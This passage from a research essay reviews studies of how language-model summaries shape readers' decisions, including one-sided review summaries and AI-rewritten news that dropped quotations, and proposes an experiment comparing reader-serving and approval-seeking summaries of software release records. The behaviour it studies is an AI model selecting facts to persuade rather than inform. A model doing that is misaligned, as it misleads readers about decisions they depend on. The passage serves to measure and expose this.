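It is less certain that human readers would respond the same way. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people judged 149 exchanges between DeepSeek-R1 and the simulated reader and found the reader's changes of mind mostly reasonable in direction and size. That makes the simulation plausible, but nobody tried to persuade the 45 people themselves.

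The tests measure how much the writer gains and how much relevant information each message contains, but not whether the reader ends up better off, which would be hard to measure for claims with no agreed answer. On questions where the truth is known, such as whether an update was faulty, the same training could reward the model for the reader's payoff instead. That would push the model towards the reader-optimal rule, at least for readers like the simulated one.

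### Asking readers what they would have wanted

Hypothetical endorsement is the hardest of the three standards to test, and a reader's satisfaction is a poor substitute for it. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information they needed. The researchers interpreted 89.3 per cent of responses as saying yes when the summary and the reviews agreed, and 80.6 per cent when they conflicted. But when the two agreed, participants saw opinions on only one side, so they were more satisfied with the more one-sided selection. Some did notice a gap, and asked for negative reviews after reading positive ones, or the reverse.

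Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, came closer to testing endorsement, because their readers later saw the original article. About 180 people read a version of a political news article that language models had rewritten. Each version was either neutral or extreme in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Another 45 read only the original. After giving their first impressions, the people with a rewritten article learned that an AI system had changed it, read the original and answered more questions.

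Learning about the AI system's role modestly increased readers' trust, but this doesn't mean they endorsed the changes. They learned about the AI system and saw the original article at the same stage, so the two effects are hard to separate. The questions were also about trust, agreement, emotions and comfort with AI-generated news, rather than endorsement of the changes. Some rewritten articles had lost quotations, although the researchers hadn't asked for their removal. To test endorsement, the researchers would have needed to ask readers whether they wanted those quotations back and what they would have cut to make room for them.

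These experiments each contain part of a full test. Alessa and colleagues compared a summary with its source, Peters and Chin-Yee included human summaries, and Khatiwada and colleagues let readers see what had changed. One experiment could combine all of this:

1. Choose records that take an hour or two to read and concern decisions whose results are already known, such as last year's software releases.
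2. Have several current models and a human editor summarise each record in the same number of lines. Ask each model for one summary that helps the reader decide and another that gets the release approved.
3. Give some people one of the summaries and others the full record. Ask everyone whether they would approve the release and how likely they think a fault is.
4. Give the people who read a summary the full record, explain how the writer chose the facts, and show them a second summary with the opposite emphasis. Ask which of the two they would have wanted.

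Because the results are known, researchers can score the decisions in step 3, which tests decision relevance. Averaging those scores over many records shows which model's selection rule serves readers best and how much readers lose when the model has a different aim. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between any two groups, the researchers need about 1,600 people in each, so even comparing three summaries with the full record would take more than 6,000 readers.

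Step 4 tests endorsement only if different people start with different summaries. Readers may approve of whichever summary they saw first, just as Thomas would approve of either doctor's advice.
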